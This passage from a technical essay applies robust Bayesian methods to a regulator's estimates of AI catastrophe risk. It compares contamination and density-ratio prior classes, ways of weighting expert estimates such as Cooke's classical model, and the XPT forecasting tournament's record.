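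The choice of base prior also matters more for contamination. To cover both XPT medians starting from the AI experts' 3%, the regulator needs an ε of 0.87. Starting from the superforecasters' 0.38%, an ε of 0.026 is enough, and the set then runs from 0.37% to 3%. The density-ratio class needs a k of 8.1 from either starting point. A k of 2.85 around 1.07%, which is halfway between the medians in log odds, reproduces the narrow XPT set exactly.

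Some of this lopsidedness is reasonable. If the argument behind a very small estimate is wrong, the correct probability has far more room above the estimate than below it. But an unrestricted contamination class allows any distribution as the alternative, including one that makes catastrophe certain. Around Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, an ε of only 0.01 therefore gives an upper probability of 1%. Someone who found a flaw in the case for safety would hardly conclude that catastrophe was certain, and falling back on Carlsmith's 5% gives only the earlier figure of 0.05%.

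Density-ratio classes have a similar defect when opinion is lopsided in odds. The median of the non-zero XPT answers was about 1%, but the wide set extends much further below that median than above it. To reach the wide set's lower end from 1%, the regulator needs a k of about 10,700, which puts the upper end at 99% instead of 37%. A density-ratio class suits errors that are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low, and the XPT answers do not have that pattern.

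### What a failed test does to the two classes

Suppose the system fails the regulator's safety test, which dangerous systems fail 50% of the time and safe ones 5% of the time. The base prior rises from 3% to 23.6%. The interval for the contamination class with ε = 0.1 becomes 21.7% to 59.3%, and the interval for the density-ratio class with k = 2.29 becomes 11.9% to 41.5%. Both intervals keep their width of 0.72 in base-10 log odds, because the test result multiplies the odds of every prior in both classes by 10.

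The density-ratio set still extends a factor of 2.29 in odds on either side of the updated base prior. The contamination set has lost its simple form, because the test changes the weight of the contamination as well as the probability of danger. Let m₀ be the probability that the base prior gave to the test result, and m_q the probability that the contamination gave to it. After the result, the contamination's weight is

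posterior ε = εm_q / [(1−ε)m₀ + εm_q].

Under the base prior, the probability of a failure is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0635. If the contamination puts all its probability on danger, the probability of a failure is 0.5, and observing one raises the contamination's weight from 0.10 to 0.47. If it puts all its probability on safety, the probability of a failure is 0.05 and the weight falls to 0.08, so no single ε describes the updated set.

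Contamination classes can also react to evidence that ought to be irrelevant. Suppose the regulator tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the AI system, and allows any contamination over the four combinations of danger or safety with heads or tails. If the coin lands heads, the set for danger widens from 2.7%–12.7% to 2.5%–20.6%. If it lands tails, the set widens by exactly the same amount. The upper figure after heads comes from a contamination that puts all its weight on "danger and heads":

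(0.9 × 0.5 × 3% + 10%) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 20.6%.

This is dilation, as with the painted coin. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) shows that it affects a contamination class whenever two events are close enough to independent under the base prior. If they are exactly independent, dilation occurs for any ε above zero. The density-ratio class around 3% would not change after the toss. The paper also proves that, among sets that surround a uniform prior symmetrically, only density-ratio classes are immune to dilation. Dilation is caused by a set's shape, so making a contamination class smaller does not prevent it.

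In a comment on the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. This seems right for the coin, because the regulator admitted priors that link the coin to the danger by allowing every contamination over the four combinations. A regulator who is sure that the coin is irrelevant should contaminate only the probability of danger, and then the toss has no effect.

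### When the unknown is a failure rate

A regulator may also want to know how often a system fails, for example the share of tasks on which it does something dangerous. The unknown is then a rate θ between 0 and 1, and a prior is a curve that spreads probability over the possible rates. Priors in the set can therefore differ in the shape of the whole curve, not just in one number.

Suppose the base prior for the rate θ is Beta(1, 99), whose density is 99(1−θ)⁹⁸. Its mean is 1%, and the probability that θ exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37.0%. With ε = 0.1, that probability ranges from 33.3% to 43.3% across the contamination class.

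The regulator runs 100 independent trials and sees no failures. The base prior becomes Beta(1, 199), and its probability of a rate above 1% falls to 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 13.5%. To find the range over the whole class, the regulator has to find the contaminations that push this figure furthest in each direction. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give the bounds, which they credit to Huber. Write P for the base prior's updated probability of the event and m₀ for the probability that it gave to the data. Let L₁ be the highest probability that any rate consistent with the event gives to the data, and L₂ the highest that any other rate gives to them. Then

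upper probability = [(1−ε)m₀P + εL₁] / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL₁],

lower probability = (1−ε)m₀P / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL₂].

A contamination has the most influence when it puts all its weight on the single rate that best explains the data. Among rates above 1%, that is a rate barely above 1%, so L₁ is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. Among the other rates it is 0, so L₂ is 1. The base prior gave a run of 100 successes a probability of 99/199, or 0.4975. The bounds are therefore

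upper: (0.9 × 0.4975 × 0.1353 + 0.1 × 0.366) / (0.9 × 0.4975 + 0.1 × 0.366) = 20.1%,

lower: (0.9 × 0.4975 × 0.1353) / (0.9 × 0.4975 + 0.1) = 11.1%.

The interval is slightly shorter in percentage points than before the trials, but its width in log odds has grown from 0.18 to 0.31. The log-odds width changes here because "above 1%" covers many different rates. A run of 100 successes is much more probable under a prior that concentrates on 1.01% than under one that concentrates on 10%, so the members of the set no longer share a likelihood ratio.

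### Surprising data

Suppose instead that 5 of the 100 trials fail. Under the base prior, 5 or more failures had a probability of only 3.0%. The probability of exactly 5 was 1.55%, whereas a contamination that puts all its weight on a rate of 5% gave that result 18.0%. The posterior ε for this contamination is

0.1 × 0.180 / (0.9 × 0.0155 + 0.1 × 0.180) = 0.56.

The regulator first gave the base prior nine times the weight of its rival, but after five failures in 100 trials, the rival has more weight. This is the worst case over all contaminations, because that result is more likely at the rival's failure rate than at any other. A rival with a failure rate of zero would now have no weight.

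A larger posterior ε makes a conclusion fragile only where its probabilities under the base prior and the favoured contaminations differ substantially. The rate is probably above 1% under both, with a probability of 98.4% under the updated base prior and between 96.4% and 99.3% across the whole class. The probability that the rate is 5% or more is 6.4% under the updated base prior but ranges from 2.8% to 59.1% across the class.

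Al-Labadi and Evans call this situation prior-data conflict, meaning that the true value lies in the tails of the prior. They find that their preferred methods are robust when there is no such conflict but may fail when there is. Those methods rank each possible value by how much the data have raised its probability. The top-ranked failure rate here is 5%, and it does not depend on the prior. The range built from this ranking can be very sensitive to contamination, but Al-Labadi and Evans prove that it is the least sensitive of the ranges that contain the top-ranked value and have no more than a given posterior probability.

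### Why k survives updating

In a density-ratio class, k does not change when the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the relative weight of any two rates by the ratio of their likelihoods. That ratio is the same for the base prior and every other member, so the factor between them stays the same. The updated class is all the priors within a factor k of the updated base prior, and the odds of any event still run from 1/k to k times the updated base odds.

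| Question | Data | Base prior | Contamination, ε = 0.1 | Density-ratio, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate above 1% | before the trials | 37.0% | 33.3% to 43.3% | 22.7% to 54.0% |
| Rate above 1% | no failures | 13.5% | 11.1% to 20.1% | 7.3% to 23.8% |
| Rate above 1% | 5 failures | 98.4% | 96.4% to 99.3% | 96.9% to 99.2% |
| Rate 5% or more | before the trials | 0.62% | 0.56% to 10.6% | 0.31% to 1.2% |
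| Rate 5% or more | no failures | 0.004% | 0.003% to 0.14% | 0.002% to 0.007% |
| Rate 5% or more | 5 failures | 6.4% | 2.8% to 59.1% | 3.3% to 12.1% |

Wasserman (1992), in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors*, proved that only density-ratio classes keep their form both when the analyst updates on evidence and when the analyst drops some of the unknowns. This makes them convenient for repeated testing, because the regulator can start each round from the result of the last without recomputing the class.

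The last row of the table shows the drawback of this stability. Five failures should make the regulator doubt a prior that gave them such a low probability. The contamination class reflects that doubt, with an interval that reaches 59.1%. The density-ratio interval reaches only 12.1%, because no prior in the class gave high rates much more weight than the base prior did. If the base prior is badly wrong, so are all the others. Smith and Rigat (2011), in *Isoseparation and robustness in parametric Bayesian inference*, note that differences between priors, measured by density ratios, persist whatever the data.

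Smith and Rigat also object that the measure separates priors that almost everyone would regard as the same. For example, Beta(1, 98) has an average rate of 1.01%, compared with 1% for the base prior, but the ratio of the two densities grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%, so no k is large enough to admit Beta(1, 98) to the class. Smith and Rigat propose comparing priors only over the values where the updated prior puts most of its weight. If the comparison covers only rates between 0 and 10%, a k of 1.11 is large enough to admit Beta(1, 98).

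A more flexible version of the class avoids both problems. As *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* explains, an analyst can draw one curve below the prior and another above it, and admit every prior that fits between them after rescaling. The class with a single k is the special case in which the upper curve is k times the lower one. If the curves have different shapes, the upper one must have the heavier tail, or the two would cross. The ratio r of the area under the upper curve to the area under the lower one measures the size of the class.

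Suppose the lower curve has the shape of Beta(1, 99) and the upper curve the shape of Beta(1, 19), which has an average rate of 5%. The smallest r that keeps them from crossing is 5.2, and the resulting class includes Beta(1, 98). After 100 trials, r falls to 1.7 if there were no failures and rises to 23 if there were five. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* uses the size of the updated class to detect conflict between priors and data. This doesn't work when the two curves have the same shape, because r then always equals k.

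The regulator can still learn the failure rate when k is constant. DeRobertis and Hartigan show that, as data accumulate, the range of estimates across the class becomes proportional to the standard deviation of the updated prior. With k = 2, the average rate can differ from the base prior's by about 0.28 standard deviations in either direction. A hundred times as much data makes both the standard deviation and the range about a tenth as large.

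### Restricting the contaminations

The contaminations that set the bounds in the failure-rate example are implausible. To reach 20.1%, someone must put all their alternative opinion on a rate barely above 1%, which happens to be where it most affects the answer to the regulator's question. Berger and Berliner therefore also consider classes that allow only symmetric contaminations with one peak, or only contaminations that leave the whole prior with one peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, work out the resulting ranges for averages, variances and probabilities.

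In an example of Sivaganesan's, an unknown quantity has a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and a measurement of it has an error variance of 1. The analyst computes the interval that contains the quantity with 95% probability under the base prior, and asks how that probability changes over the class with ε = 0.1. Sivaganesan requires every prior to keep a single peak at 0. Huber's formula gives the corresponding bounds for arbitrary contaminations:

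| Measurement | Any contamination | Single peak at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% to 95.9% | 94.5% to 95.1% |
| 3 | 55.2% to 97.3% | 86.1% to 96.3% |

The restriction removes almost all of the uncertainty for the unsurprising measurement of 1. For a measurement of 3, further out in the tail of the base prior, it still removes much of the uncertainty but leaves a range of 10 percentage points.

Another restriction fixes some of the probabilities. Experts often have a firm opinion about a few quantiles, such as the value that the unknown has a 25% chance of exceeding, and much less firm ones about the curve between them. The analyst can then admit only contaminations that agree with the base prior on those quantiles. Both restrictions narrow the ranges in the failure-rate example, again with ε = 0.1:

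| Contaminations allowed | Rate above 1%, after no failures | Rate 5% or more, after 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 11.1% to 20.1% | 2.8% to 59.1% |
| Density never rises as the rate rises | 11.1% to 14.8% | 4.1% to 27.3% |
| Probability of a rate above 1% stays at 37% | 11.9% to 15.3% | 4.3% to 36.6% |

A density that never rises cannot spike at 5%. It can favour high rates only by giving at least as much weight to every lower rate, including many that fit the data poorly. It can still spike at 0, where the base prior peaks, so the lower bound after no failures is still 11.1%. Sivaganesan prevents this by capping the contamination's peak density. If no contamination may be denser than the base prior's peak, the lower bound rises to 11.9%.

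The restrictions also change how quickly data reduce the effect of contamination. With arbitrary contaminations, an estimate can remain sensitive to a very small amount of contamination however many data arrive. *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures* (Sivaganesan, 1996) shows that this sensitivity disappears as data accumulate if the contaminations' densities share an upper limit. The gap between the highest estimate in the class and the value that best fits the data then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the slopes of those densities also share a limit, the gap shrinks like 1/n, so four times as many observations cut it to a quarter instead of a half.

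Analysts can also restrict density-ratio classes, for example to symmetric priors with one peak, as Bose does in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*.

None of these restrictions on shape applies to a single yes-or-no event, because a contamination of one probability has no shape. The analyst can limit only its value. Suppose the base prior is 3% and ε is 0.1. Capping the contamination at 37%, the top of the wide XPT set, shrinks the interval from 2.7%–12.7% to 2.7%–6.4%. The regulator then needs a reason for the 37%, and so must again choose among published estimates. But the choice matters less than before, because the contamination has only a tenth of the weight. Raising the cap from 37% to 50% would move the upper end from 6.4% to 7.7%.

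### Eliciting ε and k from experts

Few analysts have ready-made values of ε and k. Smithson, in *Elicitation*, calls the elicitation of imprecise probabilities relatively unexplored and sorts most methods into three groups: asking for numbers directly, translating verbal expressions such as "somewhat likely", and asking people to judge candidate intervals.

Asking experts for ε directly would mean asking for the chance that the reasoning behind the base prior is worthless, which they could easily misunderstand. A forecaster who says "there is a 10% chance that I'm wrong" may mean that the correct figure could be 6% instead of 3%. In a contamination class, the same 10% goes to priors that may assign the event a probability of 100%. Showing the forecaster the resulting interval of 2.7% to 12.7% would reveal the misunderstanding.

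It is safer to ask for a central estimate p₀ and an interval from a to b, and to calculate the smallest class that covers it:

- ε is the larger of 1 − a/p₀ and (b − p₀)/(1 − p₀).
- k is the larger of the odds of p₀ divided by the odds of a, and the odds of b divided by the odds of p₀.

Suppose an expert gives 3% with a range from 1% to 10%. A contamination class requires an ε of 0.67 to reach the lower bound, although 0.07 would be enough to reach the upper bound. With an ε of 0.67, the set runs from 1% to 68%, which the expert would surely reject. A density-ratio class requires a k of 3.6 to cover the range, and its set runs from 0.85% to 10%, so it is clearly the better description of this kind of answer.

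An expert whose lower bound is exactly zero fits neither class, because the bound reaches zero only if ε = 1 in the contamination class or k is infinite in the density-ratio class. This is a practical problem, because the climate experts whom Kriegler and colleagues questioned often gave a lower bound of zero. An analyst would have to ask such experts for the smallest probability they would still take seriously.

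The spread of opinion in a group can replace one expert's interval. The middle half of the answers from the XPT's AI experts runs from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. Covering that range from the median requires a k of 12.3, which raises the top of the set to 28%, or an ε of 0.92, which raises it to 92%. But the spread measures disagreement among experts, who could all share a mistake, so a k taken from it is better as a minimum than as a final answer.

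An unknown with many possible values, such as a failure rate, needs more than one interval. Rinderknecht, Borsuk and Reichert (2011), in *Eliciting density ratio classes*, start from the usual questions about quantiles or probabilities but let the expert answer with intervals. The expert also suggests shapes for the lower and upper curves, which excludes priors with unreasonable shapes. The analyst then looks for the class with the smallest r that is compatible with all the answers, so vaguer answers lead to a larger r.

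An example shows why the shapes matter. Suppose an expert accepts Beta(1, 99) as the base prior and puts the probability of a rate above 1% between 25% and 50%. This requires a k of 1.8. The expert also puts the probability of a rate of 5% or more between 0.1% and 2%, which requires a k of 6.3. A single k must be the larger of the two, and it then allows the probability of a rate above 1% to run from 9% to 79%, far wider than the expert's range of 25% to 50%. An upper curve with a heavier tail can allow more doubt about high rates without adding as much doubt about low ones.

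Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, make a similar adjustment to contamination classes. They argue that people are usually less sure of a prior's tails than of its main body, and suggest an ε of about 0.1 for the body and up to 0.4 for the tails. Varying ε this way works only if the expert has fixed the total probability of each region, because otherwise the mixture's probabilities may not add up to 1.

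Their main example concerns whether an unknown quantity is below zero. The base prior is bell-shaped and centred on zero, with half of its probability in a middle region and a quarter in each tail. With an ε of 0.2 everywhere and a measurement of 0, the posterior probability varies by 0.21 over the class. If the expert is certain of the middle region, it varies by only 0.13, even with a larger ε of 0.5 in the tails.

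Moreno and colleagues use this to decide what to ask next. When they allow doubt about only one region at a time, the middle produces a range of 0.17 and each tail a range of 0.03, so the next question should be about the middle. If the expert confirms that half of the middle region's probability lies below zero, the overall range falls from 0.21 to 0.087. For a measurement of 1, the range would stay at 0.14 even if the expert answered infinitely many more questions about the tails.

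An analyst can also question experts about a set of probabilities with the aim of solving a particular decision problem, as Nakharutai, Troffaes and Destercke do in *Elicitation for decision problems under severe uncertainties*. A regulator could calculate the smallest ε or k that would change the decision, then ask the experts whether they doubt the estimate that much. Many people who could not choose between a k of 5 and a k of 8 could say whether an estimate might be wrong by a factor of 100.

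## Weighting estimates by expertise

A hull cannot weight estimates by expertise. Each estimate is either included or excluded, and one that falls inside the interval set by the others changes nothing, however expert its source. A regulator who trusts one source far more than another can reflect that only by excluding the less trusted source. Giving expert estimates more weight requires a different way to build the set of priors.

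This example uses three answers to the XPT question on extinction by 2100: the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the AI experts' median of 3%, and the AI experts' 75th percentile of 12%. Their hull runs from 0.38% to 12%, a width of 1.55 in base-10 log-odds. The regulator's threshold is still 1%.

### Four ways to use weights

The simplest use of weights is to pool the estimates into one number. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

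p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the weights add up to 1.

A geometric pool multiplies the odds, each raised to the power of its weight:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃.

With equal weights, the linear pool of the three estimates is 5.1% and the geometric pool is 2.5%. High estimates dominate a linear pool of small probabilities, and here the 12% estimate alone accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Low estimates have more influence on a geometric pool, which is zero if any estimate is zero. If the lowest estimate were 1 in a billion instead of 0.38%, the linear pool would fall only to 5.0%, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.016%.

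If the regulator trusts the superforecasters most and gives the three estimates weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the linear pool is 2.1%, which supports restriction, and the geometric pool is 0.82%, which supports letting the system run. The decision still depends on the pooling method.

Few people could defend a weight of 70% over one of 60%, so an analyst may prefer to allow a range of weights, as Kriegler and colleagues did for climate experts. The credal set then consists of every pooled value that weights in the range can produce. With three estimates, if each weight may differ from an equal share by up to half of that share, the weights run from 1/6 to 1/2. The lowest linear pool puts 1/2 on the lowest estimate and 1/6 on the highest. If the weights may take any values, the credal set is again the hull.

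A cut-off uses weights only to decide which estimates to exclude. If the minimum weight is 15%, the regulator drops the 12% estimate because its weight is 10%, and can then take the hull of the other two or pool them.

The last method widens an estimate into an interval, which is wider for less reliable sources. If the regulator considers a source reliable with probability r, an estimate of p becomes the interval from rp to rp + (1−r). This is the epsilon-contamination class with ε = 1−r. At 30% reliability, the 12% estimate becomes an interval from 3.6% to 73.6%.

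| Method | Result | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.38% to 12% | 1.55 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 5.1% | 0 |
| Linear pool, weights 70/20/10 | 2.1% | 0 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 2.5% | 0 |
| Geometric pool, weights 70/20/10 | 0.82% | 0 |
| Linear pool, weights within 50% of equal | 3.2% to 7.1% | 0.36 |
| Linear pool, weights within 100% of equal | 1.3% to 9.0% | 0.89 |
| Geometric pool, weights within 50% of equal | 1.4% to 4.4% | 0.52 |
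| Geometric pool, weights within 100% of equal | 0.76% to 7.7% | 1.04 |
| Cut-off at 15%, then hull | 0.38% to 3% | 0.91 |
| Cut-off at 15%, then linear pool | 0.96% | 0 |
| 12% discounted to 30% reliability, then hull | 0.38% to 73.6% | 2.86 |

In the last three rows, the set shrinks when the regulator drops the least trusted source, but grows to almost twice its original width when the regulator discounts that source and takes the hull. Discounting and hulls work poorly together because a poorly informed source shouldn't add back probabilities that better sources have ruled out. If the regulator instead averages the lower and upper ends of the three intervals separately, the result is 2.3% to 25.7%.

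### Cooke's classical model

The weights so far have come from the regulator's own opinion of the sources. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to derive them from a test instead. Analysts have used his method, called the classical model, for nuclear safety, ice sheets, food-borne disease and the eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert first answers seed questions. The analyst knows the true answers or will soon learn them, but the expert does not know them. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins in about those proportions.

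The calibration score measures how well the shares match. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. Let N be the number of seed questions, pₖ the stated probability of bin k and sₖ the share of true answers in it. The statistic is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

and the calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close match. With 20 seed questions, and misses split evenly between too high and too low, the scores are:

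| True answers outside the 90% interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide intervals, so the information score is higher for narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' values and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this range that bin k covers, the information for that question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), and the score I is the average over all questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because those values spread the probability evenly. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16.

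An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off α. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions, scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the α that gives this average the highest C × I.

Suppose the sources of the 0.38%, 3% and 12% estimates missed 4, 6 and 8 of the 20 answers, and had information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2. Multiplying each source's calibration score by its information score gives 0.62, 0.157 and 0.012, so the weights are 79%, 20% and 1.5%. The linear pool is then 1.08%. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove the third source and lower the pool to 0.91%, on the other side of the threshold. If the first and third sources swapped scores, the pool without a cut-off would be 10%.

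Calibration affects these weights far more than informativeness does. The third source was twice as informative as the first but got about a fiftieth of the weight because it missed four more answers.

### How well performance weights work

The early evidence for the model had a flaw. Cooke and a colleague compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged both methods by the product of calibration and information, which the performance weights maximise. They also tested both methods on the same seed questions that had set the performance weights.

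Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) answered the second objection in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, using data from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. For each study, they used about 80% of the questions to set the weights, scored the pools on the rest, and repeated this for the other ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this strong would be about 1 in 5 million.

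The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This trade is awkward for a robust analysis, because the regulator cares more about whether the set contains the truth than about whether it is narrow.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and compared the resulting scores with the experts' real scores. The real scores varied far more than the shuffled scores, so some experts are persistently better than others, at least within one set of questions.

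Most experts do badly, however. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Calleo re-examined 45 published studies and found that 75% of 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. When most experts score badly, the classical model tends to give nearly all the weight to one or two people. In a study of political violence, all 15 scored experts were below 0.001, and the least bad of them received 98% of the weight.

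Small numbers of seed questions add to the problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that 1,546 judgements are needed to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. The studies that Calleo re-examined had between 7 and 21 seed questions.

The questions may also share a cause, so that one surprise can make an expert wrong on many of them, but the calibration score assumes that they are independent. In Calleo's simulations with correlated true answers, the classical score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo derives a limit of 3.7/ρ on the effective number of questions, where ρ is the lowest correlation between any two of them, so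 at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones.

A forecaster's errors on AI questions are likely to be correlated. Scores on different AI tests all depend on how fast the technology improves, so a forecaster who misjudges the pace gets most of them wrong.

Calleo's correction for overlap makes the scores more accurate but did not improve the pooled forecasts in simulations. Choosing the cut-off α to maximise the pool's score did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19%. A regulator who adopts the classical model for AI danger therefore has some reason to keep every source in the pool.

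A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the questions of interest (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). Hanea and Nane consider the best seeds to be predictions about the same subject, and the worst to be known facts about a neighbouring one. They also want seeds in exactly the same format as the real question, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. Two studies found a negative relationship between how well experts judged single quantities and how well they judged the dependence between quantities.

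Nobody can write a seed question about human extinction whose answer an expert could later check. The nearest substitutes are questions about AI progress or smaller disasters, and an expert's skill at answering those would have to carry over to a different subject, a longer period and a much smaller probability.

### Dropping priors that predicted badly

Another approach is to test the priors instead of the people who hold them. A linear pool already does this to some extent. When the regulator updates the pool on new evidence, the result is the same as updating each source separately and then multiplying its weight by the probability that source gave to the evidence.

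In the regulator's safety test, dangerous systems fail 50% of the time and safe ones 5%. The three sources' estimates therefore imply failure probabilities of 5.2%, 6.4% and 10.4%. If the sources start with equal weights, a failure changes the weights to 24%, 29% and 47% and raises the pooled probability of danger from 5.1% to 35%.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed the repair for belief inertia described earlier, which is called a likelihood-ratio cut. After each observation, the analyst finds the highest probability that any prior in the set assigned to all the evidence so far, drops every prior that assigned less than a fraction α of that probability, and updates the rest.

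With α at 1/5, one failed test removes none of the three priors, because the failure was half as probable under the 0.38% prior as under the 12% prior. After two independent failures that ratio falls to 0.11, which is below α, so the 0.38% prior is removed. The range of updated estimates then narrows from 27.6%–93.2% to 75.6%–93.2%, and its width in base-10 log-odds falls from 1.55 to 0.64. Bayes' rule alone would have left the width unchanged.

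The 0.38% prior probably does not deserve this cut in weight. Its holder has already moved to 27.6% in response to the two failures, so the cut penalises the original opinion a second time. A low prior for a rare danger is not a mistake merely because the danger turns out to be real in one case.

The rule is also lopsided for small probabilities, so a regulator who uses it will lose low estimates and keep high ones. However strong the evidence of danger, a prior p scores at least p/p_max times as much as the best prior, where p_max is the highest prior in the set. For 0.38% against 12% this limit is 0.03, so strong evidence of danger can remove the low prior. When the evidence points to safety, the limit is (1−p)/(1−p_min), where p_min is the lowest prior. For 12% against 0.38% this is 0.88, so no amount of evidence of safety can remove the high prior unless α is above 0.88.

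### What the XPT record shows

The XPT offers a real record to which both approaches could apply. By the time of its follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On the four AI questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts had given these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
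| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad alone, the experts' probability for the outcome was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The same burst of progress produced all four results, so they are not independent. If they were, the combined ratio would be the product of the four ratios, about 65, and a likelihood cut at 1/20 would exclude the superforecasters. If the four results are worth two independent ones, the combined ratio is 8, and if they are worth one, it is 2.8, so the superforecasters would stay in the set in either case.

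Although the experts had an advantage in part of the tournament, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The groups in the tournament differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

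On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Their better record on AI could therefore reflect a general expectation of fast change as much as insight into the field.

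The most important result for weighting, mentioned earlier, is that individuals' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their estimates of existential risk. The analysis covered all participants, not only the experts. Weighting people by their short-run accuracy would therefore not shift the pooled estimate of extinction much in either direction. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging extinction, but this can't be checked because nobody knows the right answer.

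Later forecasts of AI progress show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, most LEAP forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

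Some of the people most worried about AI have forecast its progress comparatively well. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

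### From near-term accuracy to extinction

Kokotajlo's good record on AI benchmarks gives the regulator little reason to give his estimate of catastrophe more weight than Thorstad's. In their answers to Carlsmith's model, the two almost agreed on whether powerful AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, the step closest to forecasting progress. They disagreed most about whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether power-seeking would disempower all of humanity, and a good benchmark record is little evidence of sound judgment on either question.

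The record is relevant to estimates that assume slow progress. The XPT superforecasters thought human-level AI unlikely before 2050, and gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the experts' 9%. Someone who now expects AGI much sooner should not keep the superforecasters' 0.38% unchanged. It would be more sensible to ask the superforecasters for a new estimate that assumes faster progress. The gap between the two groups would probably remain large, as it did when both assumed AGI by 2070.

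Waiting to see whether extinction occurs would not help weight these estimates, because survival would barely favour one group over the other and extinction would leave nobody to score them. Superforecasters gave extinction by AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001% and AI experts gave it 0.02%, so survival to 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03. These ratios are too close to 1 for any usable likelihood cut to separate the two groups.

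Better seed questions might help somewhat. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists, to develop questions about AI risk using a method called conditional trees. The useful questions are those that will be answered within a few years and whose answers would change an expert's estimate of the long-run danger. An expert who performs well on such questions has shown some skill in judging the steps of the argument, a skill that benchmark forecasts do not test.

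### The records of AI forecasters

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions, so their track records should soon be much longer than any person's. It is less clear whether a regulator can use them to weight AIRO's forecasts.

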